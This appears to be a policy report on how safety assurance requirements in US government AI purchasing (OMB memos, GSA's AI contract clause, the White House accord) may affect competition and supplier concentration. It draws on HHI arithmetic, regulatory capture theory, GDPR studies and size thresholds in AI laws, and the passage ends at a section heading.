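# Safety assurance requirements, competition and supplier concentration in government AI markets

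## What governments ask of AI suppliers, and how concentration is measured

Government agencies buy artificial intelligence much as they buy other software. An agency publishes what it needs, companies offer products and prices, and a contracting officer, the official authorized to sign the contract, chooses among the offers. The products range from chatbots for office staff to systems on classified military networks. Besides considering price and performance, buyers increasingly ask for assurance, which is evidence that a product or its supplier meets a safety or security standard. This evidence may be a developer's own account of how it tested a model, a security certificate, or an outside auditor's report.

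There are two disputes about these demands. The first is whether they reduce competition. Producing the evidence takes money, staff and time, which together make up the supplier's assurance burden. Critics fear that this burden shrinks the bidder pool (the firms able and willing to compete for a given kind of contract) and shifts contracts to incumbents, the firms that already sell in the market and usually have their certificates in place. The second dispute is whether having only a few suppliers makes capable AI systems easier or harder for officials to supervise.

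Whether safety requirements reduce the number of suppliers and whether a small pool of suppliers helps or hurts oversight are separate questions, though people often argue them together. A market can end up with three suppliers for reasons unrelated to paperwork, such as the cost of training a large model. Someone may also accept that audits reduce the number of suppliers and still want them, because they think officials can inspect three companies more closely than thirty. Researchers can test whether a requirement drove firms away by counting bidders before and after it took effect. Judging how a small pool affects oversight requires cases in which officials managed, or failed, to check, correct or replace a supplier.

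### Three costs, and why size matters

Complaints about "compliance costs" usually don't distinguish between the costs of meeting a standard, documenting compliance, and third-party assessment. For example, if a rule requires a supplier to keep an agency's data apart from its other customers' data, the cost of meeting the standard is the engineers and servers needed to build the separation. The cost of documentation comes from describing how the separation works, keeping the logs, and collecting signed statements from subcontractors. The cost of third-party assessment comes from paying an accredited outside firm to inspect the system and waiting until that firm has a free slot. Only documentation and third-party assessment count toward the assurance burden.

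The distinction matters when a firm drops out of bidding. The rule works as intended if the firm has poor security and cannot afford to build the separation. But if a firm with good security leaves because it has no compliance staff or cannot pay the assessor, the government loses a supplier it would have wanted. Self-assessment, in which the supplier checks and declares its own compliance, removes the assessor's fee, but the buyer then has only the supplier's word.

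Much of the assurance burden is a fixed cost, which stays the same however much a firm sells. Suppose a certificate costs $200,000. For a company with $100 million in government sales, that is 0.2 percent of revenue. For a company with $1 million, it is 20 percent, probably more than its entire profit. A newcomer may also have to pay before it knows whether it will win anything. If it has a one-in-five chance at a $2 million contract with a 10 percent margin, its expected profit before paying for the certificate is 0.2 × $200,000, or $40,000, so a certificate for this contract alone is not worth more than that. An incumbent that already has the certificate avoids this expense. A firm can spread the cost of one certificate over many bids if every agency accepts it, and it doesn't risk paying for a certificate and then losing the bid if the rules let it certify after winning.

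### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of sales.

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist has 100 percent of sales and scores 100², or 10,000. Six equal suppliers each hold 16.67 percent, which squares to about 278, for a total of about 1,667. Three equal suppliers each hold 33.33 percent, which squares to about 1,111, for a total of about 3,333. In general, n equal firms score 10,000 divided by n.

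The 2023 Merger Guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. The 2010 version set the threshold at 2,500. A market with six equal suppliers scores 1,667, one with five scores 2,000, and one with three scores 3,333. The 2023 guidelines presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. A merger between two of the six suppliers would meet that test, because it would raise the index by about 556 points to 2,222. Regulators designed these thresholds for judging mergers, however, and 1,800 does not mark any particular change in a government tender.

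Squaring market shares gives large firms most of the weight, so a market with many registered suppliers can still measure as concentrated. Suppose 100 companies are on an approved list, which only permits them to receive orders. Three take 30 percent of spending each, and the other 97 split the remaining 10 percent equally. The three large firms contribute 2,700 points, and the other 97 together contribute about one. This market is more concentrated than one with four equal firms, which would score 2,500.

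For the same reason, the number of contract holders is little guide to how concentrated a market is. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. If the eight had equal shares, the market would score 1,250 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, but it would score 4,400 if one company had 65 percent and the others 5 percent each.

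The HHI also depends on how the market is defined. Ten application vendors, companies that build products on someone else's model, might each hold a tenth of an agency's spending, giving a fairly low HHI of 1,000. If all ten use the same developer's model, the HHI for the underlying models is 10,000. The HHI is calculated from the winners' shares, so it can miss changes in bidding. An assurance rule might cut the bids per contract from six to two while the same firm keeps winning.

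### The budget office's memos

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy through numbered memos. These bind agencies, and they affect companies only through the terms that agencies write into contracts.

OMB issued M-25-22, the first of the two current AI purchasing memos, on April 3, 2025. In its announcement, the White House (2025) blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The memo is mainly about maintaining a working market. It directs agencies to prefer American AI, avoid contracts that lock them into a single vendor, and stop suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent.

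The second memo, M-26-04, added more paperwork. It implements a July 2025 executive order that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which the order defines as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A supplier can meet the basic requirement by providing an acceptable use policy, a model or system card (a developer's summary of how a model works and how it performed in tests), guidance for users, and a channel for their complaints. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, OMB adopted the memo on December 11, 2025, it took effect on March 11, 2026, and it expires on December 11, 2027. The March date was the deadline for agencies to revise their procurement policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes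 Transparency Requirements*. The memo exempts models under free, open-source licenses and models that a contractor uses only incidentally for its own administration.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) also leaves national security systems to other policies. Military suppliers are covered by separate schemes such as the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and cloud services go through an approval program called FedRAMP.

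Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation helps competition by keeping the burden light for small newcomers, but lenient treatment of existing contracts hurts it by sparing the firms that hold them, so even a light requirement falls mostly on later entrants.

### The General Services Administration's clause

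One example of these demands is GSAR 552.239-7001, a contract clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) first published in draft on March 6, 2026. GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalog from which other agencies order. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) noted that the draft covered AI sources, intellectual property, data use and performance, and would have overridden a seller's own licensing terms. Contractors at first had about a week to comment. After objections, GSA put off the clause and extended the deadline to April 3, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

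In a second draft in June, GSA narrowed the subject to data in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and added protections for sellers. These include an exemption for trade secrets and a chance to fix a breach before GSA ends a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed several changes but called the obligations on developers of open-weight models unworkable, asked for a phased timetable, and warned that the compliance burdens could have disproportionate effects. Open-weight developers publish a model's parameters, so that anyone can run it, but not its training data and code. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major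 issues with the possible exclusion of open-source AI and with the neutrality principles. Large incumbents therefore did not simply welcome the clause as protection from smaller rivals, though their published complaints were more about which models they could use than about paperwork.

GSA adopted the clause at the end of September 2026 through a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its standing regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, gave October 19 as the effective date and said contracting officers could use the clause immediately and amend existing contracts at their discretion. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule on November 6. The formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, had no date when GSA adopted the clause.

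The final version mainly adds documentation requirements. According to the law firm Wiley's October 13 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the prime contractor (the firm that holds the contract) must pass the terms down to subcontractors, collect their attestations and keep records of how it vetted them. It must report a material violation within 72 hours and, within seven days, any change that materially increases biased output, weakens a model's safety guardrails or degrades its performance. On request, it must hand over documents and testing methods tied to the neutrality principles, even though GSA removed the list of principles.

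The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. It does not have to use an accredited assessor. Instead, the government reserves the right to run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend use of the model at any time. The supplier avoids an auditor's fee but takes on a risk that is hard to price. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what unsolicited ideological content means. A sudden suspension would hurt a small company with one government customer more than a large one with fifty.

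GSA eased some of the terms between June and September. They now reach only subcontractors that handle government data, in line with Nvidia's argument that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25 percent of the affected order. Prime contractors need not pass the rules on foreign control down to fully open models, whose developers publish code and data as well as parameters, but this exemption does not cover open-weight models. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, saw many improvements but warned that parts of the clause could make it harder for technology companies to enter the public market. The group is an interested party, and the clause is too new for anyone to have counted bidders under it.

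### The White House accord

Outside auditors do appear in the third set of commitments, but there the law drops out. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

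- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets it as formal self-regulation that leaves open the possibility of later laws.

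The September text had no dates. The administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

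A supplier can lose its contract for ignoring the GSA clause, whereas a company that misses an accord deadline risks embarrassment. Companies that never sign the accord can still bid, so it cannot shrink the bidder pool by itself. That could change later, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the text allows that lawmakers may one day codify the measures. Every supplier of frontier models would then have to meet terms that six incumbents had worked out for themselves.

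An outside check on suppliers can be compulsory and still cheap. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers on many contracts that involve personal data or IT services to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate or show equivalent controls. For the basic certificate, an outside certification body reviews a firm's answers to a questionnaire about its defenses; a higher tier adds hands-on technical testing. The basic fee is a few hundred pounds and rises with the number of employees. The scheme covers ordinary cybersecurity, not the behavior of AI models, which is much harder to examine with a questionnaire.

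## The case that assurance rules shut out small suppliers

Critics of assurance rules argue that the fixed cost of proving compliance keeps out small suppliers along with unsafe ones, however good the small suppliers' products are. Most of these critics do not object to safety standards themselves. They are concerned about requirements that cost hundreds of times as much as a basic Cyber Essentials certificate, whose fee is too small to deter many firms from bidding.

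### When it pays to bid

A firm that must qualify before it can compete for a contract will do so only if

p × m × V > F

where p is its chance of winning, m its profit margin, V the contract's value and F the cost of qualifying. The left side is the profit the firm can expect on average. If one certificate is good for several bids, the firm adds up the left side over all of them. F is the assurance burden alone, without the cost of the security work itself.

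Suppose a certificate costs $200,000 and lasts three years. Two firms are equally good at winning contracts and earn the same margin, but one is much larger.

| Over three years | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bids | 6 | 60 |
| Value of each contract | $1 million | $5 million |
| Chance of winning each | 25% | 25% |
| Profit margin | 10% | 10% |
| Expected profit before the certificate | $150,000 | $7.5 million |
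| Cost of the certificate | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected profit after the certificate | −$50,000 | $7.3 million |

The small firm stays out, even though nothing in the example makes its product less safe. The large firm spends less than 3 percent of its expected profit on the certificate.

Averages also understate the small firm's problem, because the firm pays the $200,000 before its first award and cannot get it back if its bids fail. The large firm recovers its whole cost with a single win, but the small firm earns $100,000 per win, so it must win at least three of its six bids to come out ahead. It has about a 17 percent chance of doing that and a slightly higher chance of winning nothing.

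Delay can turn a small firm's expected gain into a loss. If the certificate cost only $120,000, the firm could expect to gain $30,000. But if it waits six months for an assessor while paying a compliance engineer $10,000 a month, it can expect to lose $30,000. Such waits are likely where assessors are scarce, and AI auditing is a new field. Accountants took several decades to start becoming a profession, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an article on the feasibility of AI regulation by a group based mainly at Stanford.

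An incumbent, with its certificate already paid for, can profitably chase a $300,000 contract for which no newcomer would think of qualifying.

The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on the number of bidders. If an agency awards ten contracts of $2 million each during the life of a certificate, at a 10 percent margin, the total profit available is $2 million. If the bidders are identical and each needs to recover $200,000, the market can support ten. At $400,000 it can support five, and the HHI rises from 1,000 to 2,000, past the 1,800-point line for high concentration. Firms stop leaving at that point because each exit improves the chances of winning for those that stay. Those firms may also raise their prices, which could keep a sixth firm in the market at the government's expense.

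### Why an incumbent might want the rule

Rules can exclude small suppliers without anyone intending it, but a second strand of the argument holds that established firms may actively seek costly rules. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic statement of this view, the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. A politically influential industry could ask the state for cash, but new firms would enter to claim a share. Control over entry would keep them out, so Stigler predicted that every industry with enough power would seek it.

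Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate truckers had also fallen for decades while their freight grew, despite more than 5,000 applications a year. But these agencies could reject qualified applicants, whereas any supplier that passes the assessment and pays for it can get a security certificate. Stigler also noted that politics can favor small firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent.

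*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses when the largest firm can profit from a rule that burdens every firm. Unlike predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up, raising rivals' costs does not require the firm to take losses, and it can be profitable even if no rival leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the dominant firm.

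Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that take its price as given. If a rule raises the small firms' cost of producing one more unit by ΔMC, they supply less, and the dominant firm can keep its own output unchanged while the price rises by

ΔP = ΔMC ÷ (1 + e / ((1 − s) × f))

Here s is the dominant firm's market share, e measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and f measures how strongly small firms expand. The dominant firm gains from the rule if the price increase, ΔP, exceeds the increase in its own average cost. Suppose the rule adds $10 a unit for the small firms and $3 for the dominant one, which has half the market, and that e is 1 and f is 2. The price rises by $5, so the dominant firm gains $2 on every unit it sells. If buyers must have the product at any price, e is zero and the price rises by the full $10.

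A certificate fits this model imperfectly because its cost does not grow with each unit sold. Such a fixed cost does not change a firm's prices, but it determines whether the firm takes part in the market. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak (2015) showed that a firm can gain by raising everyone's fixed costs, even if its own rise as much as its rivals'.

Suppose that, before fixed costs, each firm would earn $225,000 in a market of three, $144,000 in a market of four and $100,000 in a market of five. With a fixed cost of $110,000, four firms can survive, and each keeps $34,000. Now one of them persuades the government to adopt a rule that raises the fixed cost to $144,000. Four firms would now each earn nothing, so one leaves. The remaining three keep $81,000 each, more than twice what they had, even after paying the extra $34,000. In the model, a firm that could choose the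 size of the increase would keep raising it until it was alone. The result depends on the instigator being sure to stay in the market. It also depends on profits per firm falling steeply with the first few competitors and more gently after that, as they do in most standard models.

Guha and colleagues describe a case that fits the theory. Pymetrics, a seller of AI hiring software, released an open tool for auditing such systems. It then worked with a political strategy firm to lobby for the New York City law that requires employers to have hiring algorithms audited for bias, and secured seven cosponsors. It is unclear from this episode whether Pymetrics hoped to burden its rivals or just to sell more software to nervous employers.

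Stigler's theory does not easily explain why many industries fight new rules. A 2021 ProMarket article on his legacy judged such opposition too common to ignore and concluded that economists still lack a good theory of how regulation begins. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, for example, all objected to parts of the June draft of the GSA clause. But the entry condition has the same effect whether or not anyone wanted the rule. In the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a rule can improve safety on balance and still protect large firms. Examples include the cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective, and the bank rules of 2010, which led many smaller banks to exit.

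### The argument applied to AI

Guha and colleagues examined proposals to regulate AI through disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They expected the most harm to competition from licensing, which requires a developer to get the government's permission before building or releasing a model. Heavy requirements before and after release might be too expensive for smaller developers and could amount to a partial ban. They also worried that extensive audits would most burden small companies and those that update their products continuously. Vague audit rules would add to this burden, because firms and their auditors would spend time working out what the rules meant.

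They supported some oversight. A 2023 policy brief on the same research, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, recommended third-party audits with government supervision to check industry claims without a large increase in the government's own staff. The current American purchasing rules are at the lighter end of their list. The budget office's memo and the GSA clause mostly require disclosure, and the White House accord calls for auditors but is not binding. The critics fear that the requirements will grow.

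More recent writers have focused on staffing. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), large firms can hire compliance teams, while small ones must pay consultants or spend time building the skill themselves. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites two estimates of the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act: up to €400,000 for some systems, or up to an additional 17 percent of development costs. Both are upper limits and cover the engineering needed to meet the law as well as the paperwork. A flat €400,000 would be ruinous for a company that spent €500,000 developing its product and trivial for one that spent €500 million, whereas a 17 percent surcharge would burden both in proportion.

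Developers of open-weight models also object to assurance rules. Such a developer publishes its model for free, and another company builds a product on it and sells that product to an agency. The developer may earn nothing from the contract, in which case any paperwork costs it more than the contract brings in. It also cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded or report what their owners do to them. Nvidia and the contractors' association PSC both objected to the duties that the GSA draft placed on model developers, and the final clause partly addressed their objections.

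Supporters of open models also make a safety argument, as do Guha and colleagues. They say outsiders can find flaws more easily in a model they can examine, so rules that discourage open release may remove that check even as they add another.

### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

The best evidence from outside the certification schemes concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It requires firms to limit the personal data they process, keep it secure and respect people's rights over it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Enforcement began across the EU on May 25, 2018, which gave researchers a clear date for before-and-after comparisons.

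*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded which vendors of advertising, visitor statistics and similar services were used by more than 27,000 popular websites. The sites were scanned 14 times between May and December 2018, from a connection that appeared to be French. One week after the GDPR deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by about 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the largest vendors. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, rose by 17 percent overall, from 146 to 171, and by 25 percent for advertising, from 348 to 436. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of the two, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration among the remaining vendors fell by 6 percent.

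Google and Facebook gained even though using them lawfully took websites more work, since neither had joined the industry's standard system for passing on users' consent. Johnson and colleagues suggest that business customers may prefer large vendors because they expect better compliance and therefore less legal risk. They also tested whether users' consent favored familiar companies, but the HHI rose by the same 25 points at sites with and without consent tools.

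By the end of 2018 the overall HHI had returned to its starting level, though advertising remained 6.3 percent more concentrated. The study has no valid control group, since the law also changed how sites outside Europe behaved, and it includes only one scan from before the deadline. Johnson and colleagues therefore place most weight on the first week. Concentration may have fallen back because websites learned to comply while using more vendors, or because they became less careful about complying. Regulators did not fine any website over these practices until the end of 2020.

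*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) uses more data from before the law, covering more than 110,000 websites for 12 months before it and six months after. Peukert and colleagues also found that websites cut their requests to outside vendors. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its market share in advertising and analytics rose. The changes were largest among less popular websites, which Peukert and colleagues interpret as a heavier burden on small organizations. In Johnson and colleagues' sample of leading sites, however, the more popular sites made deeper cuts at first. The difference may come from the samples, but it is unclear which customers the law affected most. Six months is also too short to show whether Google's gains lasted.

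The study that found the largest effects, on mobile apps, is also the most disputed. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to GDPR, and found that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that GDPR reduced consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

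The entry result matters more for purchasing because it concerns products that never reached the market. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that entry fell by 47 percent and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent. The number of successes should have fallen much less if the law had filtered out only worthless apps, as a defender of it could argue.

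Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study probably overestimated exits because it lacked a control condition and a key variable. They added that other changes in the Play Store might explain the exits better. The lack of a control condition also weakens the entry figure. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found little change in concentration in a neighboring market, the companies that track users inside apps. The market's HHI, on the usual 10,000-point scale, was 1,120 in 2017 and 1,150 in 2020. When the paper gave more weight to widely installed apps, the HHI fell from 710 to 670.

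Average costs in the wider literature are smaller than the debate over them suggests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which reviews these studies, cites a 2.1 percent fall in technology firms' profits. It considers it a more robust finding that small firms bear the cost while large firms benefit, and it recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest firms. However, *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which studied visits to 5,790 websites, found that small sites were vulnerable but that the effect did not change steadily with size.

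### How far a privacy law resembles a purchasing rule

The closest parallel with the GDPR is the buyer's position. A website cannot easily hand off its GDPR liability by outsourcing, and Peukert and colleagues note that users can sue it over its vendor's violations. A prime contractor under the GSA clause is in a similar position because it must vet its subcontractors and collect their attestations. Both buyers have a reason to choose a well-known supplier even when a small one is just as good. In the entry condition, this lowers p, the small firm's chance of winning, while the paperwork raises F.

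The costs of the GDPR are less like those of assurance rules, because the GDPR also restricted what companies could do with data, and advertising vendors lost part of their business as a result. The studies measure this loss together with the cost of documents and legal advice, so they cannot isolate the assurance burden. None of the three main studies counts bidders for a contract, and an agency often picks a single winner, whereas a website with 14 vendors can drop two and keep operating.

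Enforcement could also make a purchasing rule harsher than the GDPR. Websites could ignore parts of the GDPR for two years and wait to see whether anyone was fined, but a firm without a required certificate cannot win the contract at all. The recovery of late 2018 may therefore have no equivalent in purchasing. Leaving the market is also easier, because a software company that earns 5 percent of its revenue from government agencies can decline to certify and keep the other 95 percent, while an app developer could escape the GDPR only by giving up its European users.

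## The case that assurance rules are a minor barrier, or help newcomers

The entry condition compares the cost of qualifying with expected profit, and so far this report has treated a small firm's chance of winning as fixed. Defenders of assurance rules argue that a certificate might raise that chance, because a contracting officer who has never heard of a company and cannot judge its software may otherwise give it almost no chance. They also argue that legislators can exempt small firms, that critics count existing costs as new ones, and that compliance costs are trivial next to the cost of training a leading model.

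### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the example of used cars to explain why buyers need some proof of quality. The owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon" and the buyer does not, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on offer gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

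In Akerlof's model, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, and a car of that quality is worth only 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the average drops to 0.375 and buyers will pay only about 0.56. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold.

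An agency choosing among unknown AI vendors is in much the same position, since a good demonstration shows little about how a firm handles data. Akerlof listed remedies including guarantees, brand names and licenses. A brand reassures buyers partly because they can punish a company for a bad product by not buying from it again. A newcomer has no brand, and its guarantee is worth little if it may go bankrupt, so the remedy most open to it is a certificate from a trusted outsider. But Akerlof warned that the institutions that solve the problem can themselves become concentrations of power, which could apply to auditors as well as brands.

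### Setting a minimum standard

*Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, a 1979 paper by Hayne Leland, models what happens when the state bars sellers below a minimum quality. In the blog Healthcare Economist's explanation of the model, buyers see only average quality, and better sellers need a higher price to take part because they have better alternatives elsewhere. Removing the worst sellers reduces supply, but it also raises average quality and therefore the price, which draws better sellers in.

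Akerlof's valuations show both effects. Let quality run from 0 to 1, with a minimum standard of L. If sellers with quality between L and some upper limit q take part, average quality is (L + q) ÷ 2. Buyers pay one and a half times that, or 0.75 × (L + q). The last seller to join has a valuation equal to the price, so q = 0.75 × (L + q), which gives q = 3L, up to the maximum of 1.

| Minimum standard | Sellers who trade | Price | Total gain from trade |
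|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | – | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 to 1 | 1.13 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 to 1 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Raising the standard brings in more sellers than it removes until the standard reaches one third. Raising it further only removes sellers that buyers would have been glad to have. The sellers who remain earn much more, though. A seller with quality 0.9 earns 0.10 when the standard is 0.33 and 0.45 when it is 0.80.

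It matters who writes the standard. Leland concluded that a profession or industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, and the White House accord leaves its signatories to set their own.

Even without that problem, the model supports standards only under certain conditions. According to Healthcare Economist's account, they help most where buyers care a lot about quality, demand does not fall much when prices rise, and quality costs little to provide. Leland also thought certification would probably be better than licensing, because it informs buyers without excluding anyone. An agency that requires a certificate from every bidder has in effect chosen licensing for that contract. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Metzger confirmed that lemons markets are a general phenomenon but found that Leland's case for licensing does not always hold if suppliers'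 opportunity costs fall rather than rise.

Whether a certificate pays off for a small firm depends on how much it improves the firm's odds of winning. The small firm in the earlier example, with a 25 percent chance on each of its six bids, could not recover the cost of its certificate. It would break even at a one-in-three chance. A rise from 25 to 33 percent is plausible if buyers had been avoiding unknown firms. But not every bidder's odds can rise this way, because only one bidder wins each contract. Certified newcomers can win more only if well-known brands win less or rivals leave the market.

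### Evidence from online marketplaces

The closest experimental evidence comes from online shops. A large provider of trust seals, the badges that vouch for a shop on its web page, randomly varied their display at 493 online retailers and shared data on more than 250,000 transactions. Özpolat and Jank (2015), in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, found that the seals helped more with small retailers and with shoppers new to a store, so a seal partly made up for a lack of sales history. But displaying more than two could make shoppers less likely to complete a purchase. These seals were voluntary, and the shops competed with others that had none. A mandatory certificate gives a bidder no such advantage, because all its rivals hold one too.

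In 2009 eBay replaced its badge for good sellers with a stricter one. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) found in *Certification, Reputation and Entry* that more new sellers then entered, especially in the product categories where the most existing sellers had lost their badge. The entrants were mostly very good or very bad, according to the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023). Very good entrants could hope to earn a more valuable badge. Bad ones benefited because many decent sellers now had no badge either, so buyers had less reason to distrust a seller without one.

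Neither effect fully supports the claim that assurance rules help newcomers. eBay's new badge required at least 100 transactions and $3,000 in sales over the previous 12 months, so new sellers could not have it. *Designing Quality Certificates* reports that sales became more concentrated among large sellers when eBay later changed its certificate again. Certificates can help unknown firms, but only if those firms can earn them before they have customers. A government certificate that requires past government work would not meet that condition.

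### Size thresholds in AI laws

Legislators can also leave small firms out, as California did with two thresholds in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and must meet most of the law's requirements.

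New York's RAISE Act now also defines large developers by revenue. Its earlier version used computing power, but a 2026 amendment replaced that with California's revenue figure (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives New York's financial regulator broad power to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)), so its burden could still grow.

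| Law | Heaviest duties | Lighter treatment |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue: a published safety framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, regular reports to the state | Frontier developers with less revenue publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents. Developers below 10^26 have no duties |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two thresholds: a published framework that the developer must follow | A lower tier for frontier developers with less revenue |
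| EU AI Act | Developers of general models above 10^25 operations, and sellers of "high-risk" systems whatever their size | Simpler paperwork for high-risk sellers with fewer than 750 staff and under €150 million in turnover |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the EU's computing threshold is ten times lower than California's. It matters more to small vendors that the EU's strictest rules for applications depend on what a system does, so a ten-person company selling software that screens job applicants is covered like any other seller.

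The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, eased this without removing it. Small companies, and the larger "small mid-caps" in the table, may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems must accept it (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Their quality management, meaning their written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products, need only be proportionate to their size. A trade association for small developers, which had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies, says the package addresses several of its members' concerns (*What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026)).

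The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing*. The European Commission had argued that missing technical standards and late appointments of assessment bodies could significantly raise compliance costs. Similarly, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 delayed mandatory outside audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted law requires large developers only to describe their approach to outside assessment and how much outsiders were involved.

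Thresholds weaken safety protections, as SB 53 acknowledges. Its findings say that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must reconsider the law's definitions every year.

### How a contract can undo a threshold

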